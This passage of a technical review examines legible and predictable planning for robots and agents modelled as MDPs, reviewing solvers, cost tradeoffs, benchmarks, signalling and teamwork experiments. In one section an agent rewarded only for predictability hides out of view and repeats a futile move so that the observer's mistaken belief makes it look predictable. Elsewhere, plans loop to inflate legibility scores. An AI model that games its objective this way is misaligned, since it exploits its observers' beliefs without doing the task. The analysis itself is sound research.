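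Faria and colleagues scored both methods on two measures of legibility, the PoLMDP score and the legible MDP's belief-based measure. In the test with varying numbers of goals, each method did better on its own measure, but the differences were not significant. They conclude that the PoLMDP is similarly legible and takes less time. With only 100 pairs per maze, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equally legible, but it gives some reassurance that a planner can still be legible when its observer model is slightly wrong.

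The failure rate also depends on the solver. Faria and colleagues describe solving the legible MDP by repeated simulation with a method such as UCT. Such a solver can stop at any time and return its best policy so far, so whether it fails within two hours depends on how many simulations the experimenter requires. The paper does not report that number. The test also predates Grid-RTDP. The test shows convincingly that solving a few ordinary MDPs is faster than searching over beliefs, but the 40 to 60% failure rate is for one implementation.

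### Observers who see only part

Lepers and colleagues extend the OAMDP to observers who look away or whose view is blocked. In their partially observable OAMDP (PO-OAMDP), the agent still sees everything, including what the observer sees, so it can still work out exactly what the observer believes. The model adds three components:

- a set of possible observations, one of which can be seeing nothing;
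- an observation function O(o | a, s′), the probability that the observer receives observation o when action a leads to state s′;
- a target variable ψ = φ(s, a, s′), the hidden quantity that the agent's reward concerns.

The target variable replaces the type and can change over time. For legibility, the target is the goal, which the model stores as a hidden part of the state, so an agent can switch goals partway. For predictability, it is the next action or the next state. One model therefore covers both, whereas Lepers and colleagues previously needed a separate model for predictability.

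The target can also be a fact about the world. In one scenario, an agent wants an observer to know which doors in an office are unlocked. It takes a longer route, out of the observer's sight, and reappears at a place it could have reached only through two particular doors. The observer learns that both are unlocked without having seen either.

Lepers and colleagues prove that a PO-OAMDP can express any OAMDP whose observer combines Bayes' rule with softmax policies. Their proof adds an extra type that the observer gives zero probability. They note that this is in a sense the agent's actual type, because the observer never considers that the agent might plan with an observer in mind.

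An observer with a partial view has to infer where the agent is as well as what it wants. Lepers and colleagues treat this as a filtering problem, in which someone estimates a changing hidden state from a series of observations. After observation o, the belief becomes

b′(s′) ∝ Σₐ O(o | a, s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) π̂(a | s) b(s).

The observer starts from the current belief b(s), uses the softmax policy π̂ to predict the action, predicts where the action leads, and then favours the states that fit the observation. The belief in a value of the target is the total probability of the transitions that produce it:

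β(ψ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) π̂(a | s) b(s), with the sum over all transitions for which φ(s, a, s′) = ψ.

Suppose the observer in the running example can see only the left side of the floor. If the robot goes left, the belief in A rises to 0.88, as before. If it goes straight, the observer sees nothing but can still update the belief, because a robot going to A would stay out of sight with probability 0.74 and one going to B with probability 0.96. The belief in A therefore falls to 0.43.

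If the observer can see only the right side, the robot is out of sight whether it goes left or straight, and the observer's belief in A is 0.57 in both cases. Going left then loses a unit of task return and is no more legible than going straight.

### Bounding the value from both sides

Lepers and colleagues prove that the finite-horizon problem is still PSPACE-complete under partial observation. The planner can again turn the problem into an MDP over state-belief pairs, but the belief now covers every possible state instead of only the types, so a regular grid would need far more points.

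They use a version of heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), an algorithm for POMDPs that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value. HSVI simulates runs from the start. At each step it takes the action with the highest upper bound, then follows the outcome that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty. It tightens both bounds along the way and stops when the gap between them at the start is small enough. Unlike UCT, it therefore gives a bound on how far its policy could be from the best one.

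For POMDPs, HSVI uses the convexity of the value function to extend bounds from one belief to others. Lepers and colleagues cannot do this because their value function may be neither convex nor continuous, so their version stores separate bounds for each state-belief pair it encounters.

The initial bounds also need more care. The simplest lower bound assumes that the agent receives the worst possible reward forever. If that reward is −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the bound is −100. A tighter bound assumes that the agent follows a known policy, such as the task-optimal one, and receives the worst belief reward only until it reaches the goal. If reaching the goal takes ten steps, the bound is about −10 plus the task costs. The tighter bounds usually gave better results at a given time, especially for legibility and explicability, but the simple ones sometimes did better.

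### Agents that step back into view

Lepers and colleagues tested this solver on small grid mazes with a one-hour time limit. The observer expected a softmax policy with β = 100, but this policy was less rational than that value suggests because each move had a cost of only 0.01. An extra step therefore made an action less likely by the same factor as an extra unit of cost at β = 1 in the running example.

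The table gives the value of three policies under each objective. Lepers and colleagues added the task reward to the legibility and action predictability objectives but not to the other two.

| Objective | Observer-aware policy | Task-optimal policy | Softmax policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 | −6.76 |
| Legibility, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 | −7.59 |
| Legibility, visible cells seen half the time | −3.02 | −3.26 | −4.32 |
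| Explicability | −1.05 | −1.51 | −3.09 |
| Action predictability | −1.61 | −3.41 | −6.30 |
| State predictability | −2.46 | −8.40 | −10.99 |

The reported improvements are consistent and significant, but they are measured against a softmax policy, which is a weak baseline because a softmax agent wanders. Compared with the task-optimal policy, the observer-aware policy reduces the total penalty by only 7 to 13% for legibility, but by 71% for state predictability.

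The legibility maze has three possible goals and a single row of visible cells. An agent bound for the left goal goes to the leftmost visible cell rather than the one straight ahead, where its appearance would slightly favour the middle goal. It then steps out of sight and back into that cell several times before continuing to its goal. Each appearance strengthens the observer's belief in the left goal, and so does each disappearance, because the observer notices that the agent has not moved along the visible row.

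Whether the agent should go back to appear a second time depends on how far it still has to go. Suppose the belief in the true goal is 0.88, a second appearance would raise it to 0.98, and the penalty at each step is 1 minus the belief. Going back adds two steps with a penalty of 0.12 each, then reduces the penalty by 0.10 on every remaining step, so it is worthwhile if at least three steps remain. In a smaller maze with a short path to the goal, the agent did not go back.

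The observer in the legibility problem considers only the three goals, although a person who saw a robot repeatedly move in and out of view might well decide that it was broken. When Lepers and colleagues added a random type and rewarded explicability, the agent crossed the visible row directly, at a cell consistent with all three goals.

In another maze, the agent could reach the left goal by a short path or by a longer one with more visible cells. It took the short path when the observer always saw it in visible cells, and the longer one when the observer saw it in them only half the time. In the second case, it is less realistic to assume that the agent knows what the observer has seen, because a robot can tell more easily whether it is in someone's line of sight than whether that person has noticed it.

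When the observer sees the agent's state, an undiscounted reward for action predictability ensures that the agent finishes its task. Partial observation also removes this guarantee. In the partly hidden maze, an agent with only the predictability reward found a place out of sight where it could try to move down forever. The observer believed the agent was somewhere else, where moving down made sense, and so guessed every action correctly. The experiment used a discount factor of 0.99, but removing the discount would not have helped, because the agent incurs no penalty when the observer guesses correctly.

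Adding the task reward solved the problem. The agent then passed through a visible cell early on, which removed much of the observer's uncertainty about its route. The agent that made its states predictable took a similar route but at one point stepped back a cell, because the observer thought it likely enough that the agent had drifted backwards.

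## What legibility and predictability cost in simulation

A robot that steps back a cell because the observer expects it to, or keeps stepping in and out of view, takes longer to finish its task. How much longer depends on the task and on how the designer trades off task return against the observer term. Designers either add the two, limit how much task return the agent may lose, or optimise the observer term alone.

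### Setting the price of a belief

With a weighted sum, the agent maximises

task return + w × observer term.

Suppose the observer term is the belief in the true goal. In the running example, going left loses one unit of task return and raises that belief by 0.38, from 0.50 to 0.88. The detour gives a higher total when w is above 1/0.38, or 2.63. If the belief counts for k steps and later steps don't change it, the threshold becomes 2.63/k, which is 0.53 for five steps.

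In practice, k is how long the observer would otherwise stay in doubt. If the straight route reaches a fork after two steps, and the robot's ordinary turn there reveals its goal equally well, going left removes only two steps of doubt and w has to be above 1.3. A detour is more worthwhile when the efficient routes to different goals overlap for a long way.

Choosing w is harder than this suggests because the two terms have different units, and one can outweigh the other. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) compared scores from several legibility frameworks with human judgements and found that every reward-based score correlated negatively with those judgements. These scores added a penalty for path length to a legibility term, and the penalty had more influence, so a short path could score well without being legible.

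The opposite imbalance produces very long paths. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) recounts that Dragan and colleagues added a multiple of the path's cost to their legibility objective to prevent this. The paper's own planner omits this term because another part of its objective already keeps paths short.

A limit on lost return avoids the choice of w. The agent maximises the observer term subject to

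V^π(s₀) ≥ V*(s₀) − δ,

where s₀ is the starting state and δ is the most task return the agent may lose. Hanni and colleagues' safe explicable planning applies a similar limit to explicability. In the running example, the robot may go left if δ is at least 1.

Within the limit, however, the agent ignores cost. If the observer already assigns A a probability of 0.99, an agent with δ = 1 still gives up a full unit to raise it to 0.999. Under the weighted sum, it would do so only if w were above about 116.

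The two methods can also produce different routes. Suppose the robot could veer slightly left, which would add 0.6 to the cost of reaching A and 1.2 to the cost of reaching B, and that a slight right would do the same with A and B swapped. The slight left would raise the belief in A to 0.65. If δ is 0.6 and the planner has to choose a single action, it chooses the slight left. A planner that uses a weighted sum never chooses it, because the slight left beats going straight only when w is above 4.1, and at those weights the full left move is better than both.

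Random policies change this comparison. A robot that goes fully left on 60% of trips and straight on the rest also loses 0.6 on average, and the observer's average belief in A is 0.73 instead of 0.65. But the observer learns nothing on the straight trips, so a designer who wants every observer to be informed might still prefer the slight left.

Optimising the observer term alone does not penalise lost return. Faria and colleagues' PoLMDP works this way. Faria (2023), in *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions*, describes β as controlling how closely the legible reward follows the optimal expected reward, but no value of β makes the absurd loop score worse than the left move.

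Not reporting the loss in task performance does little harm when legibility causes no loss. Faria illustrates this with a maze that has two efficient routes to goal B, one of which runs through goal A. The legible policy takes the other route and loses no efficiency. At the other extreme, the state-predictable agent in Lepers and colleagues' two-state example never reaches its goal.

### Nine planning domains

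In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2021) measured this tradeoff in nine standard planning domains, including stacking blocks and delivering packages.

The benchmark's actions are deterministic, and the planner returns a fixed sequence of actions instead of a policy, so the benchmark does not test MDP planning.

For each domain, Persiani and Hellström took ten problems with four candidate goals each and picked one goal at random as the true one. An ordinary planner generated up to 200 plans for reaching it. Their algorithm then chose the plan with the highest value of

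average legibility − κ × plan length.

Here κ is the penalty per action, which the paper calls γ. When κ = 0, the algorithm uses only the observer term. Any other value gives a weighted sum with w = 1/κ.

The table compares the chosen plans with the optimal plan for an observer who sees everything. A legibility of 1.32 means 32% more legibility than the optimal plan, and a length of 1.10 means the plan is 10% longer. The columns here follow the paper's equations because the caption of its results table swaps the names of the two measures.

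| Domain | Legibility, κ = 0 | Length, κ = 0 | Legibility, κ = 0.01 | Length, κ = 0.01 | Legibility, κ = 0.1 | Length, κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks-world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Satellite | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
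| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Miconic | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Intrusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, legible plans were on average twice as long as optimal ones, but blocks-world and logistics account for most of the increase. In the median domain, legible plans were 30% longer. The gain in legibility relative to the extra length also varied widely. Campus plans were 32% more legible and 10% longer, while grid plans were 3% more legible and 35% longer.

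Persiani and Hellström conclude that longer plans always allowed greater legibility. Intrusion is an exception when the observer sees everything, because none of its candidate plans was more legible than the optimal one.

A penalty of 0.1 removed almost all the extra length and almost all the gain in legibility. A penalty of 0.01 struck a reasonable balance in logistics, where plans were 43% more legible and 17% longer. With the same penalty, blocks-world plans were still two and a half times the optimal length.

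A single penalty κ is unlikely to suit every domain because optimal plans range from about 5 actions in campus to 31 in logistics. Making a plan 10% longer adds about half an action in campus and three in logistics, so the same κ penalises that increase about six times as heavily in logistics.

The legibility figures need more caution than the lengths. Persiani and Hellström compare the observer's belief with the truth by cross-entropy, which here is −log of the belief in the true goal. Cross-entropy falls as legibility improves, and they do not specify how they turn it into a score that rises. In the running example, the left move is 1.76 times as legible as going straight if the score is the belief itself, and 5.5 times as legible if the score is one divided by the cross-entropy.

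The scores also change oddly with κ. In blocks-world, raising κ from 0 to 0.001 left the average length at 6.24, but the reported legibility fell from 2.44 to 1.87. With a penalty this small, the algorithm should give up very little legibility unless doing so saves many actions. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how long legible plans become than of how much an observer learns from them.

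Persiani and Hellström also simulated observers who miss part of what happens, by randomly dropping between 20% and 80% of the plan's actions and parameters. The effect depended on the domain. With no penalty and 80% dropped, the legibility gain in logistics fell from 208% to 15%. Intrusion plans, which had gained nothing before, became 16% more legible and 37% longer. Grid plans grew to 2.59 times the optimal length but gained only 12% in legibility.

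The observer may also not know what the agent is giving up. In one of their examples, a scout robot searches a building while a commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. The robot's most legible route avoids the other rooms it might be heading for but crosses obstacles the commander cannot see. Their algorithm measures legibility in the observer's model and cost in the robot's, so a route that looks direct to the commander can have a high cost for the robot.

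### Loops that make no progress

Much of the extra length in blocks-world and logistics came from loops, in which the agent returns to an earlier state, for example by picking up a block and putting it back. Persiani and Hellström report that some loops could increase legibility "arbitrarily" but do not explain how, though their formulas allow at least two ways.

One way an agent can raise its legibility score is to linger, because the algorithm averages legibility over all the steps of a plan with equal weights. Suppose the observer's belief in the true goal is 0.25 for the first five steps of a plan and 0.75 for the last five, an average of 0.50. If the agent spends another 20 steps on a loop while the belief stays at 0.75, the average rises to 0.67, though the observer has learned nothing more and learned nothing sooner. Putting all the weight on the first few steps would remove this incentive.

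The other comes from how the observer judges efficiency. For each goal, the observer computes

R = cost of the best plan / cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions,

and gives a goal more probability the higher its R. Suppose the best plan for the true goal takes 20 actions and the best plan for a rival takes 5. After ten wasted actions, R is 20/30, or 0.67, for the true goal and 5/15, or 0.33, for the rival. The belief shifts towards the true goal because wasted effort is a smaller share of a long plan.

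This second effect has a limit. After 100 wasted actions, the ratios are closer together, at 0.17 and 0.05. An observer who subtracts costs, as in Dragan and colleagues' rule, would not be affected, because the wasted actions add the same amount to the cost for both goals.

The search method probably also makes plans longer. The planner finds new plans by forbidding those it has already found, so once it runs out of short plans, it can only find longer ones. Without a penalty, raising the number of candidates from 50 to 200 increased the average legibility ratio from 1.31 to 1.54 and the average length ratio from 1.36 to 2.09. The figure of 6.24 in blocks-world therefore depends partly on where the search stopped, and a longer search might have found longer plans.

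Any positive penalty eventually stops the loops. If the legibility score lies between 0 and 1, a longer plan can raise it by at most 1, so the algorithm never adds more than 1/κ actions to the optimal plan. This limit is 10 extra actions when κ = 0.1 and 100 when κ = 0.01, which helps explain why the smaller penalty did not control plan length in blocks-world.

### When actions have uncertain effects

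When actions have uncertain effects, a robot may have to give up more task return for the same gain in legibility. In the slippery version of the running example, an observer who sees only positions reaches a belief in A of 0.71 if the robot lands on the left, and stays at 0.50 if it slides into the middle. Trying to go left still loses one unit of task return, but the average gain in belief falls from 0.38 to 0.18. The detour is then worthwhile only when w is above 5.7, more than twice the earlier threshold.

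Some kinds of uncertainty don't have this effect. In Faria's mazes, a move fails 15% of the time and leaves the robot where it was. Faria chose this over letting the robot veer off course because veering could have affected legibility in unforeseen ways. These failures multiply the average number of steps on every route by 1/0.85, so a legible route that is 20% longer without failures remains 20% longer on average.

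The main papers on legibility in MDPs provide little evidence on how much task return agents lose by acting legibly. Faria's comparison of the PoLMDP with the legible MDP reports legibility, computing time and failures, but not lost task return. Miura and Zilberstein's tests of AO* and UCT scored policies on the observer-aware objective, which does not isolate the loss in task return. Lepers and colleagues' later results under partial observation have the same limitation, since their legibility values combine the task and observer rewards.

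Lepers and colleagues' predictable policies took at most two extra steps in mazes where the outcome of each move was certain. In Persiani and Hellström's coloured tunnels, a moderate adjustment for legibility slightly reduced the reward collected and increased crashes. They generated the tunnels at random, but the agent's moves, as they described them, had no random effects.

For predictability, there is some evidence from tasks with uncertain effects. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, trained agents to maximise

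discounted task return − w × entropy rate.

The entropy of a probability distribution is −Σ p log p, which is zero when the outcome is certain. The entropy rate is the long-run average entropy of the agent's next state, given its current one. If the policy assigns one action to each state, the uncertainty comes entirely from the effects of those actions. The agent can therefore learn how uncertain each action's effects are and penalize that uncertainty.

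On the slippery floor, a straight move has an entropy of 0.82, because the robot may slide either way, while a left move has 0.42. If the robot made the same trip repeatedly, the entropy term would favour going left, although an observer who expects the most efficient move would guess "straight". The measure suits an observer who has learned the agent's habits from past trips.

For such an observer, an agent whose actions have deterministic effects can be predictable without losing any task return, because it can always follow the same optimal path, which has an entropy rate of zero. An agent has to give up return only if its most efficient actions have less certain effects than the alternatives. Jarne Ornia and colleagues report much more predictable behaviour with near-optimal rewards in several robotics and driving tasks, which shows that the loss can be small under uncertainty. This result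 does not carry over to legibility, where the observer has to infer a hidden goal.

### Sending a message instead

An agent that can tell the observer its goal may not need to take a detour to show it. In Miura and Zilberstein's 2024 model, the agent chooses an action and a message together at each step, and each message can carry a penalty. For example, a self-driving car that has to pass an obstacle can show an oncoming driver that it will yield either through its actions, by slowing down or moving to the edge of its lane, or with a message, by flashing its headlights.

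In the running example, the signal for A raises the observer's belief from 0.50 to 0.80. Suppose the signal costs 0.25. The table shows the best choice for each observer weight if the belief counts once.

| Choice | Total cost added | Belief in A | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, no signal | 0 | 0.50 | below 0.83 |
| Straight, with signal | 0.25 | 0.80 | between 0.83 and 6.0 |
| Left, no signal | 1 | 0.88 | never |
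| Left, with signal | 1.25 | 0.97 | above 6.0 |

When the robot can signal, the threshold for the detour rises from 2.63 to 6.0, because an observer who has received the signal has less left to learn. The robot would go left without signalling only if the signal cost more than about 0.52, and then only for some values of w. If the observer thought false messages as likely as true ones, the signal would carry no information and the threshold would return to 2.63.

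Messages can also give the observer information about the agent's goal that efficient movement does not. Miura and Zilberstein describe a maze with five possible goals, each with a colour and a shape. An agent heading for C moves north-east, which is efficient and makes B and D less likely, but does not distinguish between A, C and E. The message "green" then makes E less likely, and "square" makes A less likely, so the observer can identify C while the agent stays on its efficient route.

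In this example, the agent waits until the belief in D has fallen before sending "green". Miura and Zilberstein present this as an advantage of planning actions and messages together, since an immediate message would have left A, C and D all likely. But their observer reaches the same final belief regardless of the order of the evidence, and an earlier message would rule out E sooner. With a belief reward at every step, waiting makes sense mainly if discounting reduces the penalty for sending the message later, or if the agent's movement might make the message unnecessary.

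In their second problem, the outcome of an action can mislead the observer. A robot arm sorts rubbish into bins but often drops an item in the wrong one. If a nappy lands in the compost, the observer cannot tell whether the arm slipped or the robot classifies nappies as compostable. A message naming the intended bin lets the observer tell which explanation is right.

The experiments used 60 random mazes and 30 random recycling problems, with message costs of up to 0.25 in the mazes and 0.5 in recycling. In half the mazes, the agent aimed to hide its goal. Miura and Zilberstein compared ordinary UCT, which tries every pair of action and message, with versions that choose one and then the other. With nine moves and five messages, including silence, ordinary UCT has 45 pairs to try at every step.

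Splitting the choice mostly helped in the recycling problems and made results worse in only a few cases. The comparison uses total costs, which combine lost task return, message costs and the belief term. It therefore measures the quality of the search, but not how often a message replaced a detour or how much task return that saved.

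## Teams in which the observer also acts

A detour that reveals the agent's goal can improve the team's result when the observer is a teammate, because the teammate can start on the right job sooner. When the observer doesn't act on the information, a detour can only lower task return. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a leader and a follower have to meet at one of several exits, and only the leader knows which one. If the leader takes its shortest route, its first five steps are equally consistent with two exits, so the follower has to trail behind and the pair make 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer route that identifies the exit early, the follower can take a shortcut, and the total falls to 16.

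### When a detour repays itself

Suppose the robot in the running example has a teammate who must join it at its goal. After the robot's first move, the teammate sets off for whichever goal seems likelier, or picks at random if they seem equally likely. The team loses L units of task return if the teammate sets off for the wrong goal. If the robot goes straight, the teammate is wrong half the time, so the team loses L/2 on average. If the robot goes left, the teammate heads for A, and the team loses only the one unit of return that the left move gives up. Going left therefore gives a higher joint return than going straight when L is above 2. The task determines the value of the information, so the designer doesn't have to choose an observer weight.

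Rewarding the belief itself can make a planner signal more than the teammate needs. This teammate only has to believe that A is more likely than B. The slight left move lowers the task return by 0.6 and raises the belief in A to 0.65, so it achieves this as well as the full left move does. It is the best choice whenever L is above 1.2, but a planner that adds a weighted belief to the task return never picks it. If the teammate instead chose between the goals in proportion to its belief, the expected loss would be L times the belief in B. L would then act as the weight w, and the full left move would be best when L is above 2.63, the same threshold as before. The value of a signal therefore depends on how the teammate turns beliefs into actions, which an OAMDP leaves out.

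The value of a signal also depends on when the teammate needs the information. *Planning with Partner Uncertainty Modeling for Efficient Information Revealing in Teamwork* (Lo, Short and Thomaz, 2020) describes a robot guiding a person along a corridor with several possible destinations. Until they are close to the first entrance, the person should walk straight ahead whatever the destination, so an early signal doesn't help. A later signal also takes less movement, because near the first entrance a small step away from it shows that the robot is going further.

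Lo and colleagues' planner maximises team reward, without a separate legibility term, and predicts how the person will respond to each of the robot's movements. In their simulation, a follower who wrongly expects to turn in at the first entrance stops there and holds up the group. Informing the follower therefore raises team reward by avoiding this delay. On all 18 survey items in a user study, participants rated this robot at least as highly as one using legible motion.

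A robot can also learn legible behaviour without any model of the partner. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, a humanoid robot reached for a button while a person tried to predict which one and press another of the same colour. The robot earned reward only for completing the joint task quickly and successfully, and its movements became more legible. Thirty people took part, and movements optimised with one person were also more legible to others. Because the partner was a real person, this is good evidence that legible movement can increase task reward overall. However, the task favoured legibility, since the person only had to guess the robot's target and act on the guess.

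### What a full model needs

An OAMDP rules out these benefits because its observer is passive. Miura and Zilberstein set out what an interactive POMDP needs in its place:

- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a, a′) that depend on the agent's action a and the teammate's action a′;
- observation functions for both of them;
- a set of possible models of the teammate, each with a record of what the teammate has seen and done and a rule that turns this record into actions.

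The models can be simple fixed rules, or they can be planners that model the first agent in turn.

That last possibility is circular, because a signal's meaning depends on how the teammate reads it, and that reading depends on when the agent would send the signal. In game theory, the solution is an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, which introduced interactive POMDPs, points out that there may be several equilibria and no clear way to choose among them.

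The running example has this problem. The robot and its teammate could agree that going straight means A and going right means B. The robot then detours only when bound for B, so its average extra cost is 0.5, half that of a robot that always signals. The opposite agreement, in which straight means B and left means A, is just as good. But if the robot follows the first agreement and the teammate follows the second, then whenever the robot is bound for A, it goes straight and the teammate heads for B, whereas without any agreement the teammate would be wrong only half the time.

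Lo and colleagues avoid the circle by stopping the reasoning after a fixed number of steps. The person in their model interprets the robot's movements as if the robot assumed everyone already knew the destination, and the actual robot plans for that person. A left move then has the same kind of meaning as it does for the softmax observer, without a prior agreement.

Some teams have no hidden goal. In *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025), a robot and a person carry an object together, and the uncertainty is about how they will cross the workspace. The method infers their joint strategy from both partners' movements and adds the entropy over the possible strategies to the robot's costs. Unlike a legibility objective, which rewards belief in the one true answer, this term favours any strategy that becomes clearly more likely than the others. If the person starts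 to favour a different route, the robot can therefore reduce the entropy by going along with it.

### A legible leader and a follower who infers

In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria and colleagues extended the PoLMDP to teams. They first trained all the agents together to perform the task, using neural networks. Each agent's action values were added to give a value for the joint action. They then kept some agents on this policy while the others learned to maximise the legibility score alongside them. Each agent chose its own actions during the tests.

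The legible agents received no reward for helping their teammates, so the experiments test whether an agent that always signals happens to improve the team's performance. They do not test a planner that signals only when a signal is useful.

Each team had a leader who knew the order of the objectives and a follower who had to infer the next one. The follower always used the optimal policy for the objective it inferred. The leader used either the optimal policy or the legible one. Faria and colleagues gave both kinds of team the same starting positions and objectives.

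In the foraging task, two agents had to work together to collect each of six food items. The researchers ran 250 simulations per condition on each of seven grid sizes. In the pursuit task, two hunters had to catch seven prey that kept as far from them as possible. The researchers ran 200 simulations per condition on each of three grids.

The table shows how often the legible team would do better if one run were drawn at random from each condition, with ties counting as half. A value of 50% would mean no advantage. These percentages follow from the test statistics in the paper. A dash means the difference was not significant.

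| Task and grid | Legible team finished sooner | Its follower identified the objective sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 5 × 5 | – | 57% |
| Foraging, 6 × 6 | 58% | 61% |
| Foraging, 7 × 7 | 60% | 62% |
| Foraging, 8 × 8 | – | 72% |
| Foraging, 10 × 10 | 59% | 76% |
| Foraging, 15 × 15 | 59% | 79% |
| Foraging, 20 × 20 | 57% | 75% |
| Pursuit, 10 × 10 | 79% | 77% |
| Pursuit, 15 × 15 | – | 62% |
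| Pursuit, 20 × 20 | – | – |

(For the follower on the smallest foraging grid, the paper prints p = 0.08 but calls the result significant. The test statistic implies about 0.008, so the printed value is probably a slip.)

Legible leaders clearly helped followers identify the next food item sooner. Followers identified each item between half a step and a full step earlier on grids up to 8 × 8, and about 8 to 17 steps earlier on the larger grids. The effect on the whole task was much weaker. On the 8 × 8 grid, the gain over six items was perhaps three to six steps, but the average time to finish fell only from 55 steps to 54. Either the leader's detours offset most of the gain or the follower could do little with the earlier information.

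The foraging task also favours legibility because neither agent can collect an item alone, so a leader who arrives first has to wait. If the follower needs six steps to reach the item, the leader can take five steps instead of four without delaying the collection.

In the pursuit task, a legible leader cut the average time to catch all the prey from about 113 steps to 90 on the smallest grid, but made no difference on the other two, where teams with either kind of leader took about 135 and 315 steps. Faria and colleagues suggest that an optimal leader's direct approach gives prey less time to cluster on a large grid, which offsets the benefit of clearer signals. They propose that the leader switch between legible and optimal behaviour as the situation changes.

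That explanation doesn't account for the follower's results. On the largest grid, followers needed about 41 steps to identify each prey, whichever leader they had. Catching seven prey in 315 steps averages 45 steps each, so the follower typically settled on the right prey only about four steps before the capture. The legible leader hardly communicated its target. The prey also didn't try to work out which of them the leader was after, and if they had, they could have exploited its legibility.

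The follower knew which objectives were possible and used a Bayesian inference rule from work on inverse reinforcement learning. This rule was close to the one assumed in the leader's score, but it may not have matched exactly, because the score is computed one move at a time and the paper does not specify whether the follower combined evidence from several moves. Even so, the follower had a correct map and no lapses of attention, so the results are closer to a best case than to what a human teammate would gain.

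### A bonus for being understood

Liu and colleagues add to the team's reward w times their bonus for reducing the divergence between the others' belief and the agent's true goal. Their legible interactive POMDP (LI-POMDP) simplifies the general model by tracking only beliefs about goals. Each agent estimates the others' goals and what they believe its goal to be. Any single-agent learning algorithm can then train each agent separately. With several teammates, an agent can give more weight to the beliefs of those whose help matters most. Faria and colleagues chose the PoLMDP for their teams partly because LI-POMDP assumes that every agent acts legibly.

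The main test was a 10 × 16 maze with four exits, in which the leader and follower had to reach the leader's exit together. Each received a reward of 1 for doing so and lost 0.1 for every move it made. The table gives the average score, excluding the legibility bonus, and the training time for 250,000 episodes.

| Method | Score | Training time in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with legibility | 0.89 | 1.3 |
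| Independent Q-learning | 0.54 | 0.2 |
| VDN | 0.49 | 7.8 |
| MADDPG | 0.00 | 3.4 |
| QMIX | −0.09 | 10.3 |
| Deep Q-network with legibility | −0.11 | 12.8 |
| SARSA with legibility | −0.19 | 0.8 |
| MAVEN | −0.22 | 17.8 |

VDN, QMIX, MAVEN and MADDPG are standard methods for training agents as a team. Q-learning and SARSA learn a table of action values, and a deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network.

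The best legible team scored 0.35 more than the best baseline, a difference equal to the penalty for three and a half moves. But the other two legible teams did worse than plain independent Q-learning, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered at least as much as the bonus. Liu and colleagues also claim a large reduction in training time, but the table supports this only against the more elaborate methods. Independent Q-learning trained more than six times faster than its legible counterpart, and the legible deep Q-network took longer than every baseline except MAVEN.

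These comparisons also mix two changes, because the legible teams had both the bonus and a follower with an explicit method for recognising goals, and the baselines had neither. Setting w to zero removes the bonus but keeps the goal recognition. Compared with that setting, the bonus raised the success rate from 15% to 20% with SARSA and by a reported 10% with the deep Q-network. With Q-learning, it raised the share of episodes in which the follower identified the exit from under 70% to nearly 100%. The follower also settled on the right exit after about a quarter of the episode instead of nearly half.

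Raising the legibility weight w from 0.01 to 0.1 further improved the follower's recognition, but the Q-learning team's score fell sharply. Liu and colleagues think the leader put too much effort into showing its intention.

The size of the bonus may explain why a small weight worked. If an observer goes from even odds on four exits to certainty, the logarithmic measure improves by 1.39. At w = 0.01, this adds 0.014, about a seventh of the penalty for one move. The bonus could settle a choice between equally short routes, but a longer detour would have to raise the shared reward enough to offset its extra moves. At w = 0.1, the bonus alone offsets the penalty for one extra move. These figures assume the finite form of the divergence. If the code kept the order printed in the paper and replaced the zeros with tiny numbers, the bonus could be many times larger.

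A second test used three agents, six landmarks and continuous movement. Only agent 1 knew the target, agent 2 could watch only agent 1, and agent 3 could watch only agent 2. The best legible team scored −1.39 and trained in 0.9 hours, compared with −1.88 and 1.4 hours for the best baseline. If agent 2 guesses the wrong landmark, acting legibly makes agent 3 more likely to infer the same wrong landmark, a weakness that a two-agent test cannot reveal.

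### Partners who have trained together

The leader and follower are more closely matched in the maze than in Faria and colleagues' experiments. At the end of each episode, the follower learns the true exit and uses the leader's path to update its recognition method. It can therefore learn whatever code the leader uses, including one that a newcomer would misread. The high recognition rates show that this follower understood this leader, but not that the leader's behaviour was legible in the ordinary sense.

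Such private codes are a known problem in cooperative games. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. According to *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), coordinating in Hanabi is difficult because strategies often rely on arbitrary signals between teammates. Liu and colleagues ran each algorithm five or six times, so they could check for private codes simply by pairing a leader from one run with a follower from another.

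Research on zero-shot coordination studies agents that must work with partners they did not train with. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a cooking game in which only one agent sees the recipe. Its partner has to infer the dish from the ingredients the first agent carries and puts in the pot. During training, the method independently swaps the two recipe ingredients in each agent's observations, so the pair cannot rely on a code tied to a particular ingredient. Carrying an ingredient the dish needs still works as a signal, because its meaning comes from the task.

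## Experiments with human observers

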